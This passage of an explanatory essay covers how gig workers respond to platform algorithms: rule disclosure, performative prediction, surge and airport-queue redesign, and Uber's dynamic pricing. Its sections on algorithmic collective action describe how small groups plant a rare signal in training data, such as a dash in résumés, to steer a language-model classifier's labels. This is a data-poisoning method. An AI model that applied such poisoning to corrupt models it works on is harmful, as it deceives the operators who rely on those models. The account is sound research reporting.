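The strongest evidence for secrecy is that error rose 23% when participants in Nairobi could see a standard rule. If a platform's formula doesn't account for gaming, publishing it could make it less accurate, and honest workers could lose jobs to those who exploit it. But the robust rules removed more than half of the added error, so some of the harm from disclosure comes from a poor choice of rule.

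Uncertainty alone may not discourage gaming much. In the linear model, a person who thinks a text is equally likely to earn nothing or two cents responds as if it earned one cent. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a vague rule would discourage people who dislike risk, but would also keep them from knowing how the institution judges them. A secret rule can also fail suddenly. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to study a rule that the lender presumably thought was safe.

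Most platforms could reasonably disclose which features count and roughly how much, and base important decisions on those that are hard to fake. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud detection. If Gojek published the exact signs it uses to detect a false location, sellers of modified apps could remove them, while honest drivers would have nothing to change.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive similarly requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use for monitoring and decisions, and what kinds of decisions these systems make or support. Platforms must also explain which data and main parameters the systems use, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. Workers are entitled to know the grounds on which a platform may suspend their account or refuse to pay them. They should receive this information in writing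 by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

This is less than participants in Nairobi saw, because the list does not include exact weights or a calculator. A courier might learn that punctuality matters more than the acceptance rate, but not how many orders they could refuse before losing priority. The 23% may therefore overstate the effect of such disclosure, although workers would have much longer than a week to act on what they learned.

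As of early December 2026, most of the EU's platform workers cannot yet rely on these rights, because a worker generally needs a national law to enforce a directive against a private company, and most governments missed the deadline for passing one. The EU's general data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The directive also gives this information to workers' representatives, who can check it against many workers' records and share their findings with drivers who have never heard of the forums.

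## How large a group must be to move an algorithm

A driver who works out a platform's rule, alone or with help from a forum, can only respond to it, but a group that supplies enough of a learned model's training data can change the rule. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the group must be and found that less than 1% of the population can be enough.

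### Planting a signal

Suppose some freelancers want a platform's model to list them as software developers. They agree to put an unusual mark in their résumés, such as a small dash after every twentieth word, and to label those résumés "software developer". If the platform trains its model on these résumés along with everyone else's, the model may learn to associate the mark with software developers. Anyone who later uses the mark would then get the label. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

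How well it works depends on three quantities:

- α is the share of the population that takes part.
- ξ measures how common the signal already is. It is the share of people whose data would carry the signal if nobody had planted it.
- Δ measures how strongly those people's data point to some other label. It is the largest lead, in probability, that another label has over the target label among data with the signal. If all such data carry one other label, Δ is 1.

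Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal. If the company uses the most accurate classifier for its data, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 join the group, α is 1%. Of the other 99,000 people, 99 (0.1%) use the same mark by chance, and all of them have the same label, which is not the one the group wants. The bound is then 1 − 99 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.901, so the group succeeds at least 90% of the time.

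The proof relies mainly on counting. For each version of a marked résumé, the most accurate classifier picks the label that occurs most often. One outsider can cancel out at most one member, so 99 outsiders can cancel out at most 9.9% of 1,000 members. The group may do better, because the outsiders are unlikely to be spread across the versions in the most damaging way. If the model can't distinguish between marked résumés, the 1,000 members outnumber the 99 outsiders and the classifier always picks the members' label.

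The group size that guarantees a given success S is ξΔ/(1 − S + ξΔ). The table gives this size for 90% success when Δ is 1.

| How common the signal already is | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |

A group can therefore make up for small numbers by choosing a rare signal. Real classifiers are imperfect, but small errors matter little. Let ε be the largest error in the label probabilities the classifier uses. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound with Δ replaced by ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε). An ε of 5% lowers the guarantee in the example from 90% to 89%. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of ε in a 2024 revision, and later papers write the term slightly differently, but those versions agree when ε is zero.

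Freelancers may not be able to choose their own labels. In that case, members who already have the target label can add the mark while the rest change nothing. Let p be the lowest probability of the target label for any kind of person in the population. With a perfectly accurate classifier, the bound becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ.

If p is 10% and the signal is as rare as before, the group now needs 9% of the population for the same guarantee.

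A group can also try to make a model ignore something, such as a gap in a person's work history. Each member labels their data with the label that would be most likely if nobody could see the gap. If seeing the gap changes the probability of any label by at most 1 percentage point for the average person, the group needs about 17% of the population for 90% success under Hardt and colleagues' bound. Members also need to know how labels relate to features across the population, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

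### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a large freelance platform. They used 25,000 to train a language model to recognise up to ten IT skills in each résumé, and kept the rest for testing. The groups inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words in their résumés. The researchers measured success by adding the dash to every test résumé and counting how often the model predicted the target skill.

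When members changed both the text and the label, they consistently controlled the prediction with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, which was 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. This reliably got the skill onto the model's list, but not to the top.

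In the theory, this weakness comes from a low p, because many résumés have almost no chance of carrying the target label. When the researchers randomly labeled a small part of the training data, which raises p, text-only groups succeeded much more often. More training also helped the groups, because a model that fits its data better picks up a planted pattern more reliably. Spacing the dashes 10 or 50 words apart made little difference.

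These results come from more than 2,000 training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers controlled both the group's behavior and the training. Members were a random sample of freelancers, they all followed the instructions perfectly, and nobody cleaned the data before training. A company that stripped stray punctuation from résumés would have removed this signal without knowing that a group had planted it.

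### Why a car park needs far more than 1%

If 1% of the drivers waiting at an airport log off, the surge price barely changes. In Schröder and colleagues' simulation of Reagan National Airport, the first 40 or so of about 100 waiting drivers could log off without raising the price.

The bound doesn't apply here because a fixed formula can't learn that an unusual pattern has a special meaning. Freelancers who plant a rare mark in their résumés only have to outweigh the few other résumés that carry it, whereas drivers who log off have to offset every driver who stays online, because the formula counts all drivers equally. Without a rare signal to use, drivers do best to act together in a small area, where a hundred people can be nearly all the drivers.

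The larger group is also harder to organise. One per cent of DoorDash's six million drivers would be 60,000 people, most of whom will never meet, while the drivers in a car park can see who has joined. The surge those drivers create ends soon after they return, whereas a planted association lasts until the company retrains the model on data without it.

Members of the #DeclineNow campaign made up roughly 0.7% of DoorDash's drivers. If each driver supplied an equal share of the training data, and the group planted a signal that otherwise occurred in only 0.01% of it, the bound would guarantee success of over 98%. But the campaign wanted higher pay on every low-paying order, and a signal changes the prediction only for cases that carry it. Drivers also have few places to plant a signal. Job applicants can add a meaningless dash to a résumé, but a driver's record consists mostly of locations,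 times and accepted or refused jobs, and changing these can cost the driver money.

### Music fans and playlists

People can sometimes influence a model without marking the cases it is later used on. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by each adding one song to a playlist. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to recommend the next songs in a playlist, and trained it on a collection of a million Spotify playlists.

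The position of the song mattered most. The model recommends only the few songs that best fit a playlist, so a song that just misses the list gains nothing. In one of the two strategies, fans put the song directly before a track that was popular in their own playlists, which concentrated their placements in similar musical contexts. In the other, they put it directly after the rarest track in each playlist. Almost half of the tracks in the collection occur only once, so a single placement can provide most of the model's information about which songs follow such a track.

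Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, the share of test playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share of training playlists in which fans planted it. With only 60 playlists, fans reached an amplification of up to 25. Songs that occurred equally often without a campaign did about 40 times worse on average. Adding the song at random or at the end of a playlist was mostly ineffective.

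The absolute effect was still small. Sixty playlists are about 0.006% of a million, so with an amplification of 25, roughly 0.15% of listeners would be shown the song. That could matter to an unknown musician, but it is very different from controlling 90% of a model's predictions. The test also ran offline with randomly chosen playlist owners. Real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists, which could help or hinder their efforts.

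### When groups collide

Other groups may be trying to influence the same model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different characters and wanted different job labels. Each group succeeded almost 100% of the time when it acted alone, but success could fall to about 25% when both acted.

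The groups chose different characters that never appeared in the original data, but the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two characters as identical. The groups were therefore in conflict, attaching different labels to the same signal, and neither could have discovered this by reading the résumés. With another pair of characters, which the software presumably treated as different, small groups did slightly better together than alone. Two groups with different characters but the same target label did not noticeably harm each other.

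Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, add this kind of conflict to the bound. With a perfectly accurate classifier, a group loses a further

(overlap between the signals) × (size of groups with other targets)/(its own size).

Suppose two groups each make up 1% of the population and want different labels. If 10% of each group's data also carry the other's signal, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. If their signals are identical, there is no guarantee. If the groups want the same label, no amount of overlap lowers the guarantee.

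This bound comes from theory alone, and a group can't calculate it without knowing what the other groups are doing. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derived versions that need only partial knowledge and checked them on classifiers trained with synthetic and US Census data.

### When members make mistakes

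Members' mistakes can also weaken a group's effect. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues had some members of a résumé group use the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. For a group making up 0.5% of the population, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members got both the character and the label wrong. Success fell much less for groups of that size when the mistakes affected only the text.

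A group that supplied 0.25% of the 20,000 training résumés, and in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group that supplied 0.5% and in which 40% did. The smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 faulty ones, and the larger group had 60 correct and 40 faulty. Since the larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, its faulty ones must have weakened its effect. They carried a similar-looking signal with random labels, much like a rival group's data.

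Organisers may therefore gain more by writing clearer instructions than by recruiting more people. The experiment used one small language model and assumed that members make mistakes independently. If a popular forum post gave the wrong character, hundreds of people would make the same mistake and in effect become a second group.

### Training with added privacy

Some companies train models with differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, apart from a very small chance of failure. A number called the privacy budget sets this limit, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 1, the factor is about 2.7.

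The usual way to train a model privately is to cap how far each person's data can push it at each step, then add random noise. This also weakens a signal that a group plants by having many people push in the same direction. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on résumés, handwritten digits, small photographs and bank customers' records, with privacy budgets from 15 down to 1, where a smaller budget means stronger privacy. On all four datasets, stronger privacy meant that a group had to be larger to achieve nearly perfect success.

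Differential privacy doesn't protect a model from large groups, because a group's budget is the individual budget multiplied by the number of members. Ten people with a budget of 1 each have a joint budget of 10, which allows them to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. Solanki and colleagues also found that a company could not use privacy to greatly reduce a group's influence without making its own model less accurate. Every member planted the signal correctly in their simulations, so the results don't show how privacy and members' mistakes would combine.

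### Anticipating others or acting with them

Workers can anticipate one another's behaviour without an organiser. For example, an applicant may avoid a popular keyword because it will lose its value once everyone uses it. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares people who anticipate one another in this way with people who act jointly.

Suppose a hiring model gives a keyword some weight, and applicants use the keyword more when its weight is higher. Heavy use makes the keyword less informative, so retraining sets its weight to 12 minus half the weight applicants responded to. If they first respond to a weight of 12, the weight changes to 6, then 9, then 7.5, and eventually settles at 8.

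Now suppose every applicant looks one step ahead. They see a weight of 12, expect the others to drive it down to 6, and respond to 6. The retrained weight is then 12 − 3 = 9, and the next is 8.25. The weight still approaches 8, only faster, so the applicants gain nothing lasting by looking ahead. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds however many steps ahead people look, even if some look further than others, as long as the loss function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model.

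An individual can predict how the model will change but can't steer it, while a group can. How much a group gains from this depends on how its aims relate to the company's. If they are exactly opposed, coordination brings no benefit when everyone takes part, because having to report worse data cancels out the gain from steering the model. If they are identical, the group has no reason to steer the model, and if they are unrelated, steering it doesn't help the group.

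Coordination can help a group a great deal when its aims partly overlap with the company's, as when the company wants accurate predictions and the group wants favourable ones. Suppose a model predicts the lowest pay at which couriers will accept an order, and the company cares only that the prediction is accurate. If couriers who now accept $4 all hold out for $7, the accurate prediction rises from $4 to $7, and the company's model is as accurate as before. A courier who holds out alone loses work without changing the prediction. Zhu and colleagues use a similar example, but assume that people can change their labels easily, whereas a courier has to give up jobs to change theirs.

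A group can become less effective as it grows. In a simulation with loan data, where the group's aims were opposed to the lender's, members gained most when the group was tiny, because the model hardly reacted to a few false reports but adjusted to many. In another simulation, a strategy designed for 30% of the population worked best at about that size. When more people joined, they pushed the model past the group's target. Organisers who can't predict turnout may therefore fall short of their target or overshoot it.

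### Who joins, and who stays

The bound takes the size of the group as given. To show how a group might reach that size, Hardt and colleagues add a simple model of joining. Taking part costs each person c and brings a benefit S(α), while those who stay out still get a share γ of that benefit. A person gains by joining if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group succeeds more than 40% of the time, and from then on it can grow by itself. Until then, an outside organisation may have to cover the early members' costs. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the group would have to succeed more than 200% of the time, which is impossible, so nobody joins.

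A planted mark is easy to copy, which makes γ high. A freelancer who hears about the dash can add it after the model has learned what it means, without having helped train the model. A secret mark would lower γ, but 1,000 people would have to keep the secret. Success could also make the label useless, since clients would learn nothing from a list that showed every freelancer as a software developer.

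Members need evidence in advance that the plan will work, particularly if they risk losing their accounts. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops methods for estimating a group's effect from data the group can observe. These estimates can take a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 members check their original résumés and none contains the mark. Even if they are a random sample, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of résumés contain it. At 0.3%, the guarantee for a group of 1% falls from 90% to 70%.

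Music fans have solved many of these problems in practice. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years following 43 leading members of 12 Chinese fan clubs, some with more than a million followers. The leaders worked out how platforms seemed to rank content, wrote tutorials, and told ordinary fans what to like, repost or play. The leaders found that rational arguments were not enough to keep fans involved, and relied on appeals to loyalty.

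The leaders estimated that about 10% of a club's followers joined in simple daily actions and 3% to 5% in complicated ones, and that participation could reach 20% for an important event such as a new album. In a club with 500,000 followers, that would mean 15,000 to 100,000 people. These are the leaders' guesses, but the pattern fits the experiments on mistakes, because the tasks that need the most precise instructions also attract the fewest people.

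Two of the researchers spent an hour or two each weekday liking and reposting alongside the clubs' fans, and one member of the team helped lead a fan community. Their involvement makes the account of how the clubs work more credible, but an enthusiast may be less likely to notice when a campaign achieves nothing.

Unlike most gig workers, fans also want the same thing, lose no income by taking part, and already have leaders they trust. Couriers compete with one another for orders. Xiao and colleagues contrast the fan clubs with the small private chat groups in which Chinese delivery workers share advice. A chat group of a few dozen people can pass on a trick, but it is far too small to supply 1% of a large platform's data.

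### From experiments to live platforms

None of these studies shows a real group shifting a deployed learned model in the way the theorem describes. The researchers trained the models themselves and chose who took part. The fans did influence live platforms. The South Korean music service Melon changed its charts in 2023 to exclude muted plays, which fans had used to push up their favourites. But muted plays work by raising a count, much as drivers who log off lower the number available, rather than by changing what a model learns.

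In a closer case from 2018, activists on Reddit upvoted large numbers of posts about Donald Trump, and Google's image search came to associate the word "idiot" with pictures of him, according to Xiao and colleagues. This resembles a planted signal, with the word as the mark and the pictures as the target. But it is unclear whether the campaign changed what a model had learned or only the pages and links that a search engine ranks. Nobody knows what share of the relevant data the activists supplied, so the case can't test the bound.

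Among gig workers, freelancers are the best placed to try. They write their own profiles, so they can easily add a rare mark. If the platform trains a model to predict good ratings, freelancers who persuade clients to give five stars also have some control over the label. To test whether this worked, a group could add the mark, wait for the platform to retrain the model, and then have a randomly chosen half of its members remove it. If the profiles that kept the mark appeared higher in search results, the model would have learned the association.

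## How platforms respond, and whether the feedback loop settles

When workers' behaviour changes a platform's data, the platform can either refit its model to the new data or change the rule workers are responding to. Theorists of performative prediction have mostly studied refitting, but in the documented cases platforms have mostly changed their rules, as Uber did when it capped the surge at Reagan National.

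### When retraining settles

In the procedure that Perdomo and colleagues study, a company deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits the best model to those data, deploys it and starts again. They prove that this leads to a single performatively stable model, whatever model the company starts with, if

ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how sensitive people are to the model. If the company changes the model's parameters by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units. The size of a shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
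- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. When γ is large, even slightly wrong parameters cost a lot, so the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

Together, these conditions mean that changing the deployed model by one unit changes the next model by at most εβ/γ units. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last, and the models converge to a single model.

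The simplest case has a model that consists of one number, θ, which predicts an outcome that averages 10 + εθ once the prediction is public. The best fit under squared error is the average outcome, so

θ(next) = 10 + εθ.

For this loss, γ and β are both 2, so retraining settles if ε is less than 1. The theorem depends only on the size of ε, but a minus sign here means a higher prediction lowers the outcome.

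| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| Long run | 20 | about 6.7 | grows without limit |

A forecast of drivers' waiting times at an airport could behave like the middle column. If the app predicts a long wait, some drivers stay away and the wait turns out shorter. The first forecast was therefore too high, and the next is too low, but by less. The other two columns show self-fulfilling predictions. For example, if a platform predicts that couriers will only accept higher pay and raises its offers, couriers may come to expect more, which raises the lowest pay they will accept.

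Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken the theorem to the 1954 argument that at least one economic forecast would still come true once published. The theorem also provides a way to find such a forecast.

The model can take a long time to reach its stable value. With ε at 0.5, it gets within 0.1 of that value in eight rounds. With ε at 0.9, the stable value is 100 and getting that close takes 66 rounds, or about 15 months of weekly retraining. Drivers could change tactics several times before then, but the theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same data.

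The conditions are also strict. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss doesn't curve, however weakly people respond. In their example, the model swings between 1 and −1 forever. Sudden changes in behaviour can rule out a stable model. Suppose an app forecasts how full an airport car park will be, and every driver comes if the forecast is below half full, but nobody comes otherwise. A forecast of "empty" fills the car park, so the company retrains and forecasts "full", which empties it again. Still, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that when an assumption fails, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, but it may settle anyway.

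When people respond only weakly to a model, a stable model is also close to the performatively optimal one, which is the best available. Their parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. With limited data, retraining is guaranteed only to get near the stable model, and this guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β).

A company can also make retraining steadier by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest reaches a stable model in a wider range of problems than using the latest round alone. In the one-number case with ε at −1.2, ordinary retraining gives 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, and the swings keep growing. If the company averages the last two rounds of data, the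 sequence runs 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1 and settles at about 4.5. Averaging doesn't help when ε is +1.2, because old and new data both push the prediction up. DoorDash's estimates of parking times average a month of records, so they already include some of this smoothing.

No gig platform appears to have published an estimate of ε for any of its models, so outsiders cannot check whether the condition holds.

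### Who moves first

In standard strategic classification, the company moves first by publishing a rule, and people respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on which side adapts faster. If a company leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers have time to work out which emails get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers move first and have to choose emails that will still get through after the filter adapts.

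Zrnic and colleagues use drivers' joint log-offs as their main example of this reversal, because the drivers act in anticipation of the algorithm's response. The example fits the theory's order of moves better than its assumption that the company learns a new model, since the surge price may follow a fixed rule. The order may also reverse again over longer periods. The price changes every few minutes in response to drivers, but if Uber keeps the same formula for a year, drivers have time to learn how to exploit it.

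"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that when one side adapts much faster than the other, simple learning methods reach the outcome that is best for the slower side, given that the faster side will respond. The slower side therefore leads, so a company can choose to lead by retraining rarely or to follow by retraining often. In logistic regression, a common type of model, both the company and the people it scores do better when the company follows, provided that the people want high scores and can change their features but not the outcome the company is predicting.

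A lender and its applicants could both gain if the lender updates its model often. If every applicant sends ten extra texts to look creditworthy, a lender that refits its model each night soon gives those texts less weight. Applicants who expect this have no reason to send them, so the lender gets cleaner data.

But this reasoning treats the population as one player. A single applicant who stops sending texts while everyone else continues looks less creditworthy, and a driver who logs off alone is also worse off. Without coordination, workers may keep responding to the current rule even when the company adapts faster than they do.

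### Strong feedback and stable signals

The retraining theorem covers models with a modest influence on the data, but a dispatch system strongly influences what drivers earn because it decides which jobs they get. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines models with a strong influence. Its main assumption is that part of the outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. In the one-number case, the stable signal is the 10.

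Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, with strength δ. Retraining then gives

θ(next) = (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ),

which settles whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the prediction no longer grows without limit but settles at 33.3. Statisticians normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, whereas here the penalty restrains the feedback.

The settled prediction is wrong, though. When the model predicts 33.3, the outcome is 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50, so the prediction would be a poor forecast of waiting times or earnings. The method does preserve the order of the predictions, which is enough for a platform that only wants to rank workers. If a second worker's stable signal is 20 instead of 10, that worker's prediction settles at 66.7, twice as high.

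Even the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some workers more than others. Suppose a platform predicts customer satisfaction and gives workers with high predictions the easiest jobs. Worker A has a signal of 20 but lives where there are few jobs to choose from, so the prediction has no effect on A's results. Worker B has a signal of 10 and lives in a busy area, where ε is 0.9. With the same penalty, A's prediction settles at 13.3 and B's at 16.7, so B ranks higher despite having the lower signal. Hardt allows for such differences and acknowledges that the stable predictions may then no longer align with the signal.

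For rankings, a company can instead rescale the predictions to a standard size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the signal under positive feedback of any strength, if the feedback is uniform. Even if display ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, the ranking slowly comes to reflect quality.

In this simple setting, a company can also measure the feedback from three consecutive models. With the penalty above, the first three retrained predictions are 6.67, 12 and 16.27. The second increase is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives the true ε of 1.2. This calculation works only if nothing else changes between retrainings. If drivers began a log-off campaign between two rounds, the company could mistake the campaign's effect for that of its model.

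A stable signal may also fail to measure what the company wants to know. If customers always give lower ratings to workers with foreign accents, whatever the model predicts, that prejudice is part of the signal, and retraining will preserve it.

### Redesigning the surge

Platforms can avoid some of these difficulties by removing the reason to game a rule. Garg and Nazerzadeh study why drivers refuse trips under a surge multiplier. Suppose a driver normally earns $0.50 a minute, and a surge that doubles this will end in ten minutes. A ten-minute trip pays $10, and after another 30 minutes at the normal rate the driver has $25. If the driver instead refuses that trip, waits two minutes and gets a 38-minute one, they earn $38, which is $13 more, because the surge rate applies until the passenger gets out.

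Now suppose the surge instead adds $12 to every trip, which costs the company the same if both trips are equally common. A driver who takes the short trip makes $17 on it and $15 afterwards, for a total of $32. A driver who waits for the long trip makes $31, so refusing the short one no longer brings a gain.

Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that under a multiplier, drivers can earn more by refusing trips in this way, and also by refusing long trips at normal times, because a long trip might make them miss the next surge. They derive prices under which accepting every trip pays best, as long as surge earnings are not too far above normal ones. The added sum comes close to these prices when surges are short and rare. In a long surge, such as one lasting all day, the multiplier can work better.

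The researchers tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing company in Texas, from early 2017. They compared what each driver who took a trip earned over the next 90 minutes with what another driver who was free nearby earned. Under the company's multiplier, a higher surge made only long trips more valuable. When the researchers recalculated pay by adding a sum to the fare instead of multiplying it, short trips gained too, by about $15 an hour during high surges.

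This was a simulation. RideAustin never paid drivers that way, and the calculation assumes they would have behaved the same if it had. Uber did adopt the flat bonus, but that doesn't show how the bonus affected refusals. Drivers also still have a reason to log off together, because they can earn the bonus in an artificial shortage as well as a real one.

### Airport queues

Airport dispatch has gone through several rounds of rule and response. When apps offered each trip to the nearest driver, drivers crowded around the terminals, much as Amazon's drivers hung phones near shop doors. Many platforms then introduced virtual queues that serve whoever has waited longest. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, describe the problem this created. (FIFO stands for "first in, first out".)

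At Chicago's O'Hare airport, a short trip paid $10 to $20 and a long one about $60. A driver at the front of a busy queue who refuses a trip gets another offer within seconds, so drivers can earn more by waiting for a long one. If each refusal takes ten seconds, a passenger who wants a short trip waits two minutes while 12 drivers refuse, and may well cancel before the trip is offered to drivers further back who would have taken it.

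The obvious remedies have drawbacks. If the app hides the destination, experienced drivers phone the passenger to ask. If it forces drivers to accept, a driver who has waited two hours may get a $9 trip. Serving the newest arrival first would discourage waiting, but drivers would consider it unfair and could regain priority by going offline and rejoining the queue.

Castro and colleagues propose dividing the queue into groups. The app offers a trip to a random driver in the first group and, if that driver refuses, to a random driver in the next group back. Drivers near the front still get the first chance at every trip, but each has to wait longer for another offer, so they have more reason to accept. Poorly paid trips reach willing drivers further back before the passenger gives up.

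In one of their examples, ten passengers a minute want a car, eight drivers a minute arrive, and passengers cancel after two refusals. Under the ordinary queue, drivers complete one trip a minute, because those at the front accept only the best-paid trips. With randomised groups, they complete eight. Offering trips at random to the whole queue would also result in eight, but drivers' earnings after waiting costs would vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 22 instead of 9.

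The evidence for the design is a proof and simulations based on 4.53 million trips from O'Hare. About 43% of those trips lacked a recorded destination, so the researchers left them out. They expect including them would make the ordinary queue look worse, since many were probably long, well-paid trips to the suburbs. The simulated drivers also follow their best strategy from the start, which real drivers would need time to learn.

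### Paying for the destination

Of two trips that start in the same place and cover the same distance, one can leave the driver much worse off. Yu and Ma (2023), in *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, give the example of Chicago's weekday morning rush before the pandemic. More than 4,000 trips an hour ended downtown and just over 1,000 began there. In residential Lake View, over 1,000 trips an hour began and about 300 ended. A driver who goes downtown may have to leave empty, so drivers have reason to refuse those trips when the surge depends only on where a trip starts.

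Earlier research cited by Yu and Ma found that the following price makes it worthwhile to accept every trip:

price = cost of the trip + value of a driver at the origin − value of a driver at the destination.

If having another driver is worth $9 in Lake View and $4 downtown, a trip from Lake View to downtown should be priced $5 above its basic cost. But the company needs to know how many passengers would travel at prices it has never charged. Yu and Ma avoid this problem by adjusting prices week by week. The company might charge $1 extra for trips downtown, see how far that evens out the shortage of drivers, then try $2.

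This is also a feedback loop, since each week's prices depend on behaviour that last week's prices influenced. Yu and Ma prove that the loop settles close to the most efficient prices if market conditions stay the same from week to week. In simulations with Chicago data from 2019 and 2020, the system brought large improvements even though conditions changed considerably. But Yu and Ma assume that drivers always go where the app sends them. If drivers logged off every Wednesday morning to raise prices, the system would treat the shortage as real and might build it into the following week's fares.

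### An offer for each driver

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance, minus a commission of 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing what it calls dynamic pricing, starting in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors Uber does not disclose. Drivers see what a trip pays before they accept it, but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. On a call with investors a year later, its chief executive described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

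*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues (2025), examines the change using records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records from Uber under data protection law, with the help of Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group.

Drivers' average hourly pay before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after it. These figures count all the time drivers were logged in and available, as a British employment tribunal did. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Waiting therefore accounts for most of the loss. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for jobs than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both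 years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The average can be lower than the median if Uber takes a small share, or loses money, on a few trips. For example, if it keeps 29% of four £20 fares and 9% of one £5 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps almost 28% of the total fares. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber did tend to take a larger share of more expensive trips.

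They also estimate that Uber kept 38% more in fares per hour of driving, after paying drivers, in 2023–24 (£11.70) than in 2020–22 (£8.47). This isn't profit, since Uber has other costs, and they mention no adjustment for inflation, which was high in those years.

Before the study came out, press reports had put Uber's share as high as 47%. An Uber spokesman replied that this was not the case when averaged over a week, and that the share had "remained stable for many years". The study's average supports that reply, but its median shows why many drivers have a different impression. Uber's own weekly figures are hard to compare with the study's because they leave out passenger discounts and third-party fees.

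The wide spread in Uber's share follows directly from the new pricing. The researchers acknowledge that the fall in hourly pay might have other causes, because demand and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers in their workshops complained that a recruitment drive had brought in thousands of competitors, and the extra drivers could have lengthened waits under any pricing rule. The 258 volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers.

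Binns and colleagues argue that the change made drivers' experience less useful. They trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in later years. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new pattern could be learned, at least with more than 60 pieces of information about each trip.

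The collapse in 2023 is weak evidence that the new prices made older data useless, because a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, which would be surprising if they had. Uber changed how it recorded some payments in 2022, which may have made that year's data a poor guide to 2023.

### Coordination without a common price

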